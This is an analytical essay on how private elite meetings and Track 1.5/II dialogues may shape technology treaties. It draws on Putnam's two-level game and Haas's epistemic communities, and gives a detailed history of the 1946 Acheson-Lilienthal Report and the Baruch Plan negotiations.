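# Elite coalitions and closed-door talks as a route to technology treaties, from the Baruch Plan to AI

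## How a private meeting could lead to a treaty

Since 1945 governments have tried several times to control a dangerous technology by treaty. Much of the work took place in private, before the public conferences, draft texts and signing ceremonies, when small groups of officials, scientists and industrialists met to discuss what a treaty might contain and who would support it. In early 1946 a group of consultants to the US government, led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, drafted a plan to place atomic energy under international control, which then meant binding international regulation or ownership. A modified version, the Baruch Plan, went to the United Nations that June and failed. Later private meetings dealt with nuclear tests, missile defences and chemical weapons, and in recent years Americans and Chinese have met privately to discuss artificial intelligence (AI).

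People who organise such meetings hope for elite convergence, meaning agreement among those who can directly make, block or shape policy, reached before the public or a treaty conference decides. Scholars disagree about how much it achieves. A private meeting may have contributed a great deal to the treaty that followed, or the treaty might have been agreed without it.

### Who meets, and in what capacity

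"Elite" here means people who can affect policy by direct intervention rather than by voting or mass protest, as in Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). The group includes politicians, civil servants, diplomats, senior defence officials and advisers, as well as some people outside the state, such as a prominent nuclear scientist or an industrialist. A little-known physicist who drafts a minister's briefing paper qualifies, but money or fame alone is not enough.

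A closed-door convening is an invitation-only meeting of such people, without an audience. Diplomats sort these meetings into "tracks" according to who attends. Track I is official diplomacy between governments, and it is the only track that can commit a state to anything. *A Primer on Multi-track Diplomacy*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which has funded many unofficial dialogues, describes the other two. In Track 1.5 talks, officials take part in an unofficial capacity alongside outside experts, and in Track II talks no government takes part.

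The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that runs its own dialogues, gives a Chinese-American series on nuclear strategy as an example of Track 1.5. From 2004 to 2019, the series brought think-tank experts and retired officials together with serving officials and military officers. Track II meetings typically have 15 to 20 participants of middling rank, such as academics, journalists and experts, according to *Track 2 Dialogues* (Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar, 2023). A process can also change track. The talks behind the 1993 Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization began as Track II and ended as Track I.

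These labels are used loosely. The opening chapter of *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice* says that the term "defies easy definition". NTI's history of informal dialogue includes a 1967 hike near Lake Geneva on which American and Soviet officials made progress towards the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Because the hikers were officials, this was arguably Track I diplomacy. A back channel is a secret line between leaders or their envoys that bypasses the official negotiators. USIP also uses the phrase for Track 1.5 and Track II, which blurs a difference in authority, since an envoy on a secret line can speak for a president, while a professor at a Track II meeting can only report what a president might think.

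### From a proposal to a treaty in force

Somebody proposes a treaty, governments negotiate the text, and their representatives sign it. Each state then ratifies the treaty, giving the domestic approval that makes it binding. In the United States, this requires the consent of two thirds of the senators voting. The parties must then comply, and each will want a way to verify that the others do, such as remote sensors or inspectors on the ground.

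A private understanding between negotiators is most vulnerable at ratification. In the standard account of the problem, *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) describes negotiation as a two-level game. At Level I, negotiators from two states bargain towards a tentative agreement. At Level II, each negotiator's constituents decide whether to accept it. Putnam uses "ratification" broadly, for any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out the deal, so the constituents may be a senate, a ministry, an army or a trade union. Each side's "win-set" is the set of all agreements its constituents would approve. A deal is possible only if the two win-sets overlap.

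Suppose two states are negotiating a ban on weapons tests, and the only open question is how many inspections a year each must admit. State B's leaders will accept at most six. In state A, 55 of the 100 senators would vote for any treaty with at least five inspections, and the other 45 insist on at least eight. The negotiators agree on six, which satisfies both governments, but the treaty fails in A's senate because only 55 senators vote for it and it needs 67. Under a simple-majority rule, the two states' win-sets would have overlapped at five and six inspections. The two-thirds rule raises the minimum in A's win-set to eight, so the win-sets don't overlap.

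Putnam points out that negotiators who knew the win-sets exactly would never submit a deal that was bound to lose. Such failures therefore require some ignorance. In the example, A's negotiators did not know what their own senators would accept, and they would not have learned this from another weekend with B's delegation.

Something similar happened in trade policy during the Kennedy Round of tariff talks in the 1960s. American negotiators agreed to abolish the "American Selling Price", a method of valuing certain imports for duty, but Congress refused to go along. Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because the negotiators meant to keep their promise but could not. It also makes other governments warier of the next American offer. Congress responded in 1974 with a law that guaranteed a yes-or-no vote on future trade agreements. The law also set up committees of private-sector representatives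 to keep in touch with the negotiators, so that people who might have sunk a deal had a say before it was finished.

The model also explains why diplomats prefer to negotiate in private. Publicity tends to draw in groups that would lose little if the talks collapsed, and their involvement shrinks the win-set. Putnam thinks this happened on both sides of the Panama Canal negotiations. Woodrow Wilson took the opposite approach in 1919, when he toured the United States to rally the public behind the Treaty of Versailles, but the Senate rejected it. Secrecy only postpones the difficulty, though, if the deal must eventually face a public vote. Putnam's example is the American-Iranian arms-for-hostages deal, which both governments seem to have wanted but which collapsed as soon as it became public.

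### Five ways a meeting might matter

Most simply, the participants in a meeting could write the proposal themselves. Governments often have no worked-out position on a new technology, and a small group with time and expertise can supply one, as Oppenheimer's consultants did in 1946. Fisher and colleagues call dialogues of this type outcome-focused, because they aim to produce a text that official negotiators can use. They cite a survey of more than 100 USIP-funded projects in which just over 30 percent fitted this description, while more than half aimed instead at building relationships. Even a good text has no obvious way of becoming a treaty unless someone takes it to an official. Researchers use the word "transfer" for the passage of ideas from the participants to other groups and to policy. According to USIP's experts, this usually happens through confidential briefings, memos, speeches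 and newspaper articles.

A meeting can also change what participants believe about the problem. Peter Haas developed the best-known theory of how expert beliefs reach governments. In *Introduction*, which opens a journal issue on the subject, Haas (1992) defines an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policymakers need. Its members share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes what, standards for judging evidence, and a policy aim. Seismologists who agree on how to tell an underground explosion from an earthquake share causal beliefs and standards of evidence, but they become an epistemic community only if they also share a view of why nuclear tests should stop and work towards stopping them.

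Haas expects such networks to matter most when officials are uncertain, for example after a crisis or a failed policy, or when a government has to regulate something for the first time and has few settled views. Experts can then shape what a state considers its interests. Although the theory seems well suited to new technologies, there is less evidence for it than its fame suggests. Cross (2013), in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*, complains that most of the research had covered only groups of scientists and single cases. Studying one case in which experts took part doesn't show what happens without them.

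Sometimes participants learn about the other side. A negotiator has good reason to exaggerate the difficulties at home, since a small win-set is a bargaining advantage. During the Panama Canal talks, the US secretary of state repeatedly reminded the Panamanians that the treaty had to satisfy 67 senators, which was true but also helped the US bargaining position. In an unofficial meeting, an expert can suggest a compromise without committing any government to it and see how the other side reacts. USIP's experts call these suggestions "trial balloons" and count them among the main strengths of Track 1.5. But a participant without authority may be wrong about what his government would accept, or may intend to mislead.

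A meeting might also unite domestic groups that could otherwise block a deal, or give a faction that is losing the argument at home enough foreign support to win. Putnam's main case is the 1978 economic summit at Bonn. West Germany promised extra public spending or tax cuts worth 1 percent of national output, Japan promised to aim for 7 percent growth, and the United States promised to free its domestic oil prices. In each government, a minority already wanted the policy that foreign governments were demanding. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt posed as reluctant but, according to his closest advisers, "let himself be pushed". American negotiators occasionally asked their foreign counterparts to press Washington harder on oil.

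Bonn was an official summit, so it shows how the mechanism works but not that unofficial meetings can trigger it. It also shows that a state need not be united to make a deal. Putnam gives an example with two possible agreements, X and Y. If 45 percent of constituents would accept only X, 45 percent only Y, and 10 percent either, then each agreement has 55 percent support against no deal, and the negotiator can bring home whichever one the other side prefers. If 90 percent would accept only X and 10 percent either, Y has only 10 percent support. American treaties need two thirds of the Senate, so 55 percent would not be enough. Division there widens the negotiator's choice only if a large middle group can accept either text, or if somebody assembles such a group. *The Ratification Premium* (2018), an article on whether hawkish or dovish leaders find it easier to ratify arms control agreements,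 draws on research showing that democratic leaders can get round domestic constraints by making deals with other elites. It adds that doves can do this too.

Finally, a meeting may train people who later hold office. Haas observes that members of epistemic communities gain influence by holding posts in advisory and regulatory bodies, where their views can outlast the crisis that first brought them in. A workshop that produced no text and changed no policy could still matter a decade later, when one of its junior participants runs a delegation. This is the hardest of the five to establish, because organisers invite promising people, who tend to rise whether or not they attend a workshop.

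### The case that meetings only record the outcome

Many scholars of international relations would say that this account overstates the influence of meetings. Realists, as Zaidi and Dafoe use the term, understand world politics in terms of power and national interest. They would expect a state to accept limits on a weapon when the weapon has become too expensive or no longer offers an advantage, and when the state can check that its rivals are complying. In their view, governments will agree on a text once those conditions hold, and no number of seminars will produce one sooner. Governments also decide who may travel to private meetings, and they are more likely to let people go when they already have some interest in a deal. That interest would then lead to both the meeting and the treaty, and the meeting would look influential only because it came first.

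Proponents of expert influence concede much of this. Haas accepts that the international distribution of power strongly conditions how far states follow the preferences of expert networks. He also reviews earlier research on links between officials of different governments. Those scholars could not show that the links had any independent effect on outcomes, and they found that the links weakened as an issue became politically important, as dangerous technologies are. Shared knowledge does not always favour cooperation either. In talks on international commodity agreements, experts came to agree that cooperation would bring no joint gains, and the effort collapsed.

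Haas reasonably replies that theories built on power explain little about the substance of what states agree. They might explain why two rivals wanted some limit on testing in a given year, but not why the treaty banned tests in one environment and allowed them in another. If that is right, meetings could shape a treaty's terms even where power decides whether there will be one. The two accounts also imply different timing for changes in a government's position. A change soon after advisers came home from a meeting, when nothing else of importance had changed, would be hard for realists to explain, while one that followed a budget crisis or a new satellite would be harder to attribute to the meeting.

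### Testing for influence

Anyone who claims that a meeting mattered needs to trace the path from the meeting to a decision, including who attended, what they concluded, which official heard it, and what that official then did. They also need to ask what would probably have happened without the meeting. The difference between that outcome and the actual one is the meeting's counterfactual influence. A meeting can have such influence even if a treaty would have been signed without it, since that treaty might have come two years later or had weaker inspections.

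Haas recommends much the same procedure, in which researchers identify the members of a network and their beliefs, follow their activities, look for credible alternatives that their influence ruled out, and consider other explanations for what officials did. He also recommends comparing countries where the experts were active with countries where they were not, and comparing the periods before, during and after their involvement. He calls these methods "straightforward but painstaking", though they seem less straightforward to apply to secret diplomacy.

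Putnam's account of the Bonn summit is a fairly good example of how to show that a meeting changed policy. He claims that without the summit, the governments would very probably not have adopted the same policies on the same scale and at the same time. For the American part, he notes that both supporters and opponents of freeing oil prices regarded the Bonn promise as instrumental in the president's decision. Agreement between opposing sides is stronger evidence than the winners' memories alone. For Japan, he cites two insiders, one of whom guessed that foreign pressure accounted for 70 percent of the outcome and the other 50 percent. These guesses show little more than that foreign pressure mattered.

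Zaidi and Dafoe warn about learning from a single historical episode. One large shock could have changed the course of events in 1946, so the final outcome is weak evidence about whether the methods were sound. They prefer to examine the moments when people received information, formed beliefs and chose a strategy. They also judge that the failure of international control was "overdetermined", meaning it had more than enough causes. A meeting can therefore achieve its purpose even if the wider negotiation was going to fail anyway.

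A private meeting can have influence without changing any identifiable decision. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, use a distinction from James Voorhees, who studied another series of Soviet-American dialogues, between direct influence on state policy and influence on the climate of opinion in which governments make policy. In their view, Pugwash, a series of conferences that brought scientists from East and West together from 1957 onwards, arguably influenced the climate of opinion and may have influenced policy directly. Their evidence includes messages of support from heads of state, acknowledgements from Henry Kissinger and Mikhail Gorbachev, and the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. This is good evidence that powerful people valued the conferences, but it doesn't show that any decision went differently because of them. Kraft and colleagues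 note that many of the documents that might show this remain classified.

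## The Acheson-Lilienthal Report: seven weeks of drafting in 1946

### Earlier attempts, 1944 and 1945

Scientists began to press for international control more than a year before the public knew about the atomic bomb. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr took the case to Winston Churchill in May 1944 and to Franklin Roosevelt that August. He wanted the United States to tell the Soviet Union about its bomb project and open negotiations before an arms race began. In his memorandum for Roosevelt, he called for a complete exchange of information, some guarantee of common security, and cooperation among scientists, but he did not explain how control would work. Churchill objected to Bohr's discussing atomic matters with Soviet citizens and thought him "very near the edge of mortal crimes".

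Roosevelt seemed friendlier. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain, he had a reputation for never contradicting people to their faces, and Bohr left their meeting believing he had made an impression. But the meeting mainly made Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk. Bohr had spoken privately with both leaders who could have changed the policy, but neither did.

Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, and James B. Conant, the president of Harvard, had more standing in Washington and sent similar ideas to the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, in September 1944. They warned that other countries could catch up within four years and that the United States could not monopolise the raw materials. They proposed sharing all scientific information, keeping only manufacturing and military details secret, and having an international organisation carry out inspections. Wu (1972),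 in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for a congressional subcommittee, gives the two men most of the credit for a committee on the future of atomic energy that Stimson led in May 1945. Bush and Conant sat on it with James Byrnes, who became secretary of state two months later, and Oppenheimer also took part. Several of the people behind the 1946 report had discussed the subject together before the United States used the bomb.

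Stimson's position kept changing. In December 1944 he advised Roosevelt to give the Soviets no atomic information without a "real quid pro quo", such as a more liberal regime in Moscow, which Stalin was never likely to grant. By September 1945, just before he retired, Stimson had dropped that condition and proposed a covenant to the Cabinet. The Soviet Union would refrain from atomic development, while the United States and Britain would share the peaceful uses of atomic energy and promise not to use the bomb. He had given no thought to safeguards or penalties. His memorandum caused so much confusion that some of those present thought he wanted to hand the bomb to the Soviets.

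Bush gave more detail in a memorandum to Byrnes that November. Under his plan, the United Nations (UN) would first set up an agency to spread scientific information. It would then build up a system of inspection while governments gradually exchanged what they knew about raw materials and plants, ending with the most secret know-how. Only then would the United States convert its bombs to peaceful uses. In December, a State Department committee under Benjamin Cohen and Leo Pasvolsky turned this into official policy, but the Cohen-Pasvolsky Plan allowed a new stage to begin before the previous one was complete. Anyone who valued the stages as protection for American secrets had reason to dislike this change.

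Byrnes took the plan to a conference of foreign ministers in Moscow the same month. He had earlier hoped that having the bomb would make the Soviets more pliable, and he became more cooperative when it did not. He left key passages about stages out of the proposal he presented, which upset President Harry Truman, and he had to put them back. He had also fought to keep atomic diplomacy away from Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a senior Republican, and other sceptics in Congress, who resented this and undermined his initiatives. In Putnam's terms, Byrnes antagonised the people who would vote at Level II while he was bargaining at Level I.

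In Moscow, Byrnes obtained Soviet agreement to a UN commission on atomic energy, and the General Assembly created it on 24 January 1946 without a dissenting vote. Zaidi and Dafoe are therefore slightly harsh in counting this diplomacy as a failure. But the United States still had no settled plan to put before the commission.

### Byrnes's committee and Lilienthal's board

On 7 January 1946, Byrnes appointed a committee chaired by Under Secretary of State Dean Acheson to study the problem. He did so partly because of the UN commission, and partly because he wanted to keep atomic policy and expertise inside the State Department and feared losing both to Congress or another part of the government. In November, Bush had unsuccessfully suggested a body that included scientists, diplomats and representatives of Congress. He complained to Stimson at the time that he had "never participated in anything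 that was so completely unorganized or so irregular". Byrnes included no member of Congress on the new committee, but he did appoint Bush, along with Conant, former assistant secretary of war John McCloy and General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the bomb.

Byrnes asked for a study of the "controls and safeguards necessary to protect this Government", a modest and defensive task that the committee soon enlarged. In the letter accompanying the finished *Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, Acheson (1946) told Byrnes that the members had decided at their first meeting, on 14 January, that they could not discuss safeguards apart from the plan the safeguards were meant to protect. They also thought the UN commission would expect the American representative to bring a plan, so they needed people who could work on one nearly full time.

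Groves opposed the board of consultants that Acheson wanted and recommended his own technical advisers instead, and he nearly got his way. He controlled most of the secret information about the bomb and had won other arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew. If his advisers had briefed Acheson's committee, the other members would have had few means of disputing what he told them.

Acheson's committee appointed a board on 23 January. The board's chairman, David Lilienthal, ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal agency that supplied electricity to much of the South. Oppenheimer had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where the Manhattan Project designed the bomb. The other three members were business executives: Chester Barnard, president of the New Jersey Bell Telephone Company; Charles Thomas, a vice president of Monsanto Chemical; and Harry Winne, a vice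 president of General Electric.

The two groups had useful connections. Zaidi and Dafoe note that Acheson had the backing of much of the State Department. Lilienthal belonged to the liberal wing that had supported Roosevelt's New Deal, and Oppenheimer brought the support of the Atomic Scientists' Movement, the groups scientists had formed to campaign for international control. Presumably, Groves and McCloy could reassure the army and the War Department, Bush and Conant knew the administrators of wartime science, and the executives could speak to the companies that might one day build atomic plants.

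### From the first meeting to the leak

The board met for the first time on the day of its appointment and worked on little else for more than seven weeks. Oppenheimer began by teaching the others about atomic energy and later took the lead in drafting. Wu notes that Winne had worked on the Manhattan Project, but nobody else on the board knew the physics as well as Oppenheimer. Zaidi and Dafoe write that his colleagues knew little or nothing about atomic energy, which cannot be true of Winne. The five men visited Los Alamos and the plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which produced material for the bomb, and spent days questioning scientists, geologists and industrial experts. Groves, who had failed to pick the consultants, helped to arrange the visits, and they thanked him. From 25 February they met almost continuously to write.

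In the introduction to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the consultants described how they had changed their minds. The difficulties had at first seemed so great that they expected only to list alternatives, with the strengths and limitations of each, and recommend none. After a month, five men "who were far apart at the outset" agreed that a plan was possible and what its essentials were. They attributed this to patient study of the facts, and thought others who went through the same process might have the same experience.

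The participants said their agreement came from weeks of absorption in the facts, which is what organisers of private meetings hope for. But they gave this account in a document they wrote to persuade people. All five were Americans working for the same government, and they learned the physics largely from one man, who also had strong views about policy. Awkwardly, their claim also implied that senators, Soviet diplomats and anyone else who had only the finished text could not be expected to share their agreement.

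The board showed Acheson's committee a first draft around 7 March and revised it twice after long discussions. Much of the argument was about stages. The board regarded the timetable as something for governments to negotiate later. It thought the order of the steps might decide whether nations accepted the plan but would not affect whether the plan worked once in force. Members of Acheson's committee wanted to know what the United States would have to give away, and how soon.

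Acheson and his colleagues used their letter to answer that question. They described four points at which the United States would release information:

1. During the UN discussions, it would disclose enough for other governments to judge whether the plan was workable.
2. When the new international agency came into being, the agency would receive most of the remaining scientific knowledge.
3. When the agency was ready to begin industrial production, it would receive the technical know-how for that.
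4. Only at the end, when the agency took over research on explosives, would it learn how to construct a bomb.

The committee estimated that the first disclosure might save up to a year for a country that could otherwise build a bomb in five, but would make no appreciable difference to a country on a slower schedule. In the letter, the committee also reassured Byrnes that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs when the talks began or when the agency opened.

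Congress took no part in these discussions, but its views would matter later. According to State Department records, Bernard Baruch, by then the American negotiator, told a later meeting with the military that Senators Vandenberg and Tom Connally had been "most emphatic" about proceeding by stages. He added that the idea was already deeply embedded in the report. The parent committee had anticipated an objection that might have defeated the plan in the United States.

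On some other points, the drafters agreed by staying vague. They did not say whether existing bombs would be destroyed or handed to the UN. Zaidi and Dafoe think this was probably deliberate, because each choice had influential supporters. The board also avoided taking sides on how long the American monopoly would last. Bush and Conant had said in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, while Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty. According to the published text, the situation would change profoundly in "the next five to twenty years", a range that nearly covered both estimates.

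The official version, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), is dated 16 March. Acheson's committee sent it to Byrnes the next day. On 18 March, Truman named Baruch, a financier, to represent the United States on the UN commission. The report leaked that month, and the State Department released it in late March as a basis for public discussion. Baruch kept some of its main elements and changed others before he presented an American plan in June.

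### How the plan was supposed to work

Most earlier proposals had assumed that nations would promise not to build bombs and that inspectors would check. The consultants thought this would fail. As Truman had acknowledged in October 1945, the first steps in producing material for a bomb are identical to the first steps in producing it for peaceful use. A nation with its own mines, refineries and reactors could therefore do much of the work toward a weapon without breaking any rule, and inspectors would have to judge what it intended to do next. Inspection would also require a great many people and cause constant friction with host governments. Only able scientists could do it well, but the work would be mainly auditing and detective work, which would not attract them.

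The consultants proposed to end national control of the dangerous activities. A new UN body, the Atomic Development Authority, would own and operate all mining, refining and production of the materials that could fuel a bomb. It would run its own reactors and laboratories and research weapons as well as peaceful uses, so that no national laboratory could surprise it. The American plants at Oak Ridge and at Hanford, in Washington state, would pass to the Authority. Nations could still do research and operate power stations with fuel from the Authority, under its licences and inspections.

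The consultants' plan made cheating easier to recognise. Suppose an inspector finds a uranium refinery that belongs to a national government. Under a system of promises and inspection, the refinery might be legal, and the inspector would have to establish where its output was going. Under the consultants' plan, the refinery itself would be a violation, because no government could lawfully own one. Acheson's committee accepted the argument and told Byrnes that an agency with "merely police-like powers" offered little hope of security if only a promise restrained national programmes.

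Any country that hosted the Authority's plants could seize them. The consultants therefore proposed to spread the plants and stockpiles among nations in a strategic balance. A government that seized the plants on its territory would clearly signal warlike intent, and other countries would have plants within reach with which to respond. The plan was meant to prevent a surprise attack by giving those countries warning and time to prepare, though it did not make atomic war impossible.

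The transition would have two phases. In the first, governments would discuss the plan at the UN, negotiate a charter for the Authority and ratify it. In the second, the Authority would take up its work step by step, starting with raw materials. Before anything else could proceed safely, it would need a geological survey of the world's deposits, which would require access to national territory. It could also open research laboratories early on. Governments would have to negotiate a schedule for the remaining steps, including the transfer of American plants, bombs and stocks of bomb material.

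In its section on the transition, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* assured readers that the United States would remain safe throughout. Some facilities for making atomic weapons would still be on American soil at every point, so if the plan broke down, the country would be in "a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". This assurance was meant for Americans, but a Soviet official reading the published report would have learned that his country had to open its mines first, and that the United States would come out ahead if the arrangement then collapsed.

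No Soviet took part in the drafting, and neither group had any foreign members. The consultants acknowledged that winning other nations' consent would raise questions they had not tried to settle. Wu criticises American policymakers more generally for relying too much on a technical plan and paying too little attention to what the Soviet Union required. It is hard to say whether a Soviet participant would have helped. Stalin appears to have made atomic policy personally and left his diplomats little freedom, so anyone he sent might have had nothing useful to reveal. But the Americans could at least have heard the obvious objections before they published.

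### Denaturing

The plan depended on separating dangerous activities, which the Authority would own, from safe ones, which nations and companies could run themselves. Atomic power was a problem because reactor fuel might also be used in a bomb. Oppenheimer proposed isotopic denaturing, in which the Authority would add a second isotope to the fuel, making it useless as an explosive but still usable in a reactor. Isotopes of an element differ in mass but behave almost identically in chemical reactions, so a nation could not separate the two by ordinary chemistry.

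If denaturing worked, it spared the board one of its hardest choices. Nations could have their own power stations without the means to make bombs, and private companies could hope to build the stations. Otherwise, the Authority would have to own every power reactor in the world or rely on inspectors to follow the fuel, and the board had already concluded that inspection was not enough. Denaturing probably made it much easier for a New Deal administrator, three executives and a physicist to support the same plan. The parent committee also praised the plan for leaving "as much freedom as possible" to national and private activity.

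The consultants acknowledged substantial limits to denaturing, on which much of the rest of the plan depended. In passages that Zaidi and Dafoe reprint, they wrote that denatured material did not "readily" lend itself to explosives, but that the added isotope could be removed. Removing it would take considerable scientific and engineering skill and complex installations, though smaller ones than those at Oak Ridge or Hanford. They also accepted that later discoveries might make denatured material usable in a bomb, and said that the line between safe and dangerous activities would need constant reconsideration.

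Other scientists criticised the report's reliance on denaturing soon after it came out. So did Groves, although he had just signed the letter recommending the report to Byrnes as the best available framework. He knew the technical issues as well as almost anyone in the government, so his signature may have meant only that he did not want to dissent at that stage. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that denaturing has not lived up to the hopes for it, and that people at the time could plausibly have foreseen this. The scientists' movement might have examined the idea more closely if it had been less busy. Zaidi and Dafoe quote the historian Barton Bernstein, who says that American scientists spent far more energy in 1946 fighting for civilian control of atomic energy at home than analysing the plans for international control.

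### A broad coalition with gaps in it

Zaidi and Dafoe contrast Byrnes's diplomacy in late 1945 with the report that followed, and conclude that initiatives with support from several constituencies were more likely to succeed. They also recommend that such coalitions have a "political entrepreneur" who can hold together people with different motives. Acheson seems to have come closest to that role, since he led the committee that recruited the consultants and put their work in a form that Groves would sign.

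The finding is plausible, but the comparison behind it is weak because the two efforts differed in other ways. The consultants had far more time for detailed work than anyone who prepared for the Moscow conference. The "success" was also limited, since the report led to a proposal but not to a treaty.

The coalition was narrower than the list of names suggests. Byrnes had already got into trouble for excluding Congress, and his committee excluded it again. Truman later chose Baruch largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable, but Baruch felt no obligation to defend a text he had not helped to write. If Byrnes had followed Bush's suggestion and included members of Congress from the start, Truman might have needed Baruch less, but the drafting would probably have taken longer than seven weeks and might have produced a less radical plan.

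The board changed what the United States proposed. Truman had already committed the country to international control, so the American representative would have taken a plan to the UN even without the board. That plan would probably have resembled the Bush or Cohen-Pasvolsky plans, with a gradual exchange of information and a system of inspection. None of the main American proposals of 1944 and 1945 had an international body owning the world's uranium mines and atomic plants.

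Some evidence also suggests that the consultants persuaded powerful people who had first favored a different approach. Bush and Conant had recommended inspection in 1944, and Bush had made it central to his own plan as late as November 1945. Four months later, both men signed a letter calling for an international agency that would do much more than inspect. Groves signed the same letter, so a signature alone proves little. But Bush and Conant, unlike Groves, had long wanted international control, and the work that Oppenheimer and the board showed them most likely changed their view of how to achieve it.

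## The Baruch Plan and the failure of the 1946 negotiations

### A negotiator the Senate would trust

Bernard Baruch was 75 when Truman named him to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. He had made a fortune as a financier and advised presidents of both parties, and few Americans had more public trust. He knew little about atomic energy, but the administration wanted him mainly for his standing with Congress, which was then arguing about who should run atomic energy at home and how much the government could tell foreigners about it. Byrnes had already antagonised some of the senators whose votes a treaty would need.

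Wu thinks the administration hoped that appointing Baruch would give it more freedom to negotiate. At first the appointment worked well. Baruch assured the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in writing that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without Congress's consent, and the chairman pledged to confirm him without a hearing. But Baruch's assurances also limited what he could offer the Soviet Union.

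Baruch proved hard to manage. The State Department published the Acheson-Lilienthal Report soon after his appointment, and he resented this because it would make the report look like American policy and him look like a mere "messenger boy". He was satisfied only after Truman and Byrnes assured him that his views would count. Truman and Baruch later disagreed about how much power Baruch had received. Truman attributed Baruch's behaviour to a need for "public recognition" and, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, soon regretted appointing him. Vanity probably played a part, but Baruch also had a fair complaint, since he would have to defend other people's work before the Senate and the world.

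Baruch chose friends and associates as advisers, among them the bankers John Hancock and Ferdinand Eberstadt and the mining engineer Fred Searls. He asked Acheson's committee and Lilienthal's board to stay on, but they declined, partly because they wanted to remain free to criticise him. Hancock did not want the board's consultants anyway, because he thought scientists brought the inflexibility of their work into politics. The two sides met a few times that spring, but after that the people who had reached agreement over seven weeks had no regular part in the negotiation.

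### What Baruch kept and what he changed

Baruch presented his plan at the Commission's opening session on 14 June. He kept the earlier plan's central idea of an international authority that would own or manage the dangerous activities and license and inspect the rest. He changed other parts of that plan or filled its gaps.

| | Acheson-Lilienthal Report | Baruch Plan |
|---|---|---|
| Punishment | Not discussed; other countries would have warning and decide what to do | "Immediate, swift, and sure" punishment for listed violations |
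| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto over punishment |
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and runs them | Nations and companies can keep them under the Authority's control; the Authority owns the uranium they produce |
| First practical step | A survey of the world's raw materials | The same |
| American bombs | Production ends at some later stage; fate of existing bombs left open | Production ends and the United States disposes of its bombs once controls are working |

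Lilienthal's board had deliberately left out punishment. Conant had told the consultants that it was a matter for the Security Council, and one of them thought it presumptuous for technical advisers to discuss it. The consultants assumed that a serious violation would probably lead to war. They estimated that a government that seized the Authority's plants would need about a year to make enough bombs to pose a significant threat, which would give other countries time to act. Baruch put the warning at between three months and a year and thought Americans should know that it was of little value. When he proposed fixed penalties, the members of both earlier groups unanimously opposed the idea as unworkable. General Dwight Eisenhower and Admiral Chester Nimitz also had doubts, but Truman approved the proposal.

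Baruch wanted to remove the Security Council veto over penalties for breaking the treaty. Any of the five permanent members could block action by the Council, so a Soviet government that broke the treaty could have vetoed its own punishment. His proposal reversed an earlier American position. When governments negotiated the UN Charter, the United States had insisted on a veto because neither the administration nor Congress would let the UN send American forces into action without American consent.

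Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace made similar arguments that Baruch's clause removing the veto was worthless. If a great power started to build bombs, they reasoned, the only real penalty would be war or the threat of it, and the other signatories could go to war without the Security Council's permission. Zaidi and Dafoe agree that the veto was strategically irrelevant. But the Soviet Union could count on few votes at the UN and valued the veto as protection, so the clause offended Moscow without making anyone safer. Baruch had also praised the clause so loudly in public that he could hardly give it up.

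Baruch listened to industry on mining. Searls doubted that an international body could manage all the world's uranium deposits, and mining executives sought Baruch out to argue against international ownership. Hancock wanted to rely more on inspection, although Acheson warned him that the Russians would not accept it as the main safeguard. Baruch settled on giving the Authority "dominion" over raw materials, with the exact form of control varying by place. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as shifting mining to private industry, which slightly overstates the change, because the Authority would still have owned the uranium the mines produced. But a nationally owned mine would no longer be an obvious violation, which weakened one of the consultants' best arguments.

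Zaidi and Dafoe also object that Baruch wanted a survey of Soviet resources before the United States had revealed anything comparable. They call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because the Americans could take the information and then abandon the process. The criticism is sound, but Baruch was not solely to blame, since the consultants had also put a survey first. He added almost nothing about the later stages. He said the United States would yield control of its facilities "to the extent required by each stage", but did not specify the stages. He did warn the Commission that the public seemed to overestimate denaturing, the technical fix the earlier plan had relied on.

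### Gromyko's reply

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered on 19 June with a proposal that put disarmament before controls. Governments would first sign a convention banning the production and use of atomic weapons, and would destroy all existing bombs within three months. Each state would pass laws to punish its own violators. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information, and another would study how to ensure compliance. The Security Council veto would remain. Joseph Nogee, a historian of Soviet policy quoted by Wu, calls this "no plan at all" but a few principles with some suggestions for further committee work. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, historians generally believe that Moscow did not expect Washington to accept the proposal.

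Neither government would accept the other's first step, because it would be at a disadvantage if the talks then broke down. If they had broken down after the first step of Baruch's plan, the surveyors would already have mapped the Soviet Union's uranium, while the United States would still have had its bombs, its plants and the experience of running them. Wallace made this objection in a widely publicised attack on the plan in September. He said that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium and of its research, and that Washington was asking to see both before deciding whether to continue the game.

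Under Gromyko's proposal, the United States would have destroyed its bombs and stopped making more, with no inspectors in place to see whether the Soviet Union was building its own. The American army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, while the Soviet Union kept large forces. American planners relied on the bomb to make up the difference. In July, Truman told Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure that others could not arm against it. Soviet representatives conceded that they could not guarantee that an agreement on controls would follow the ban.

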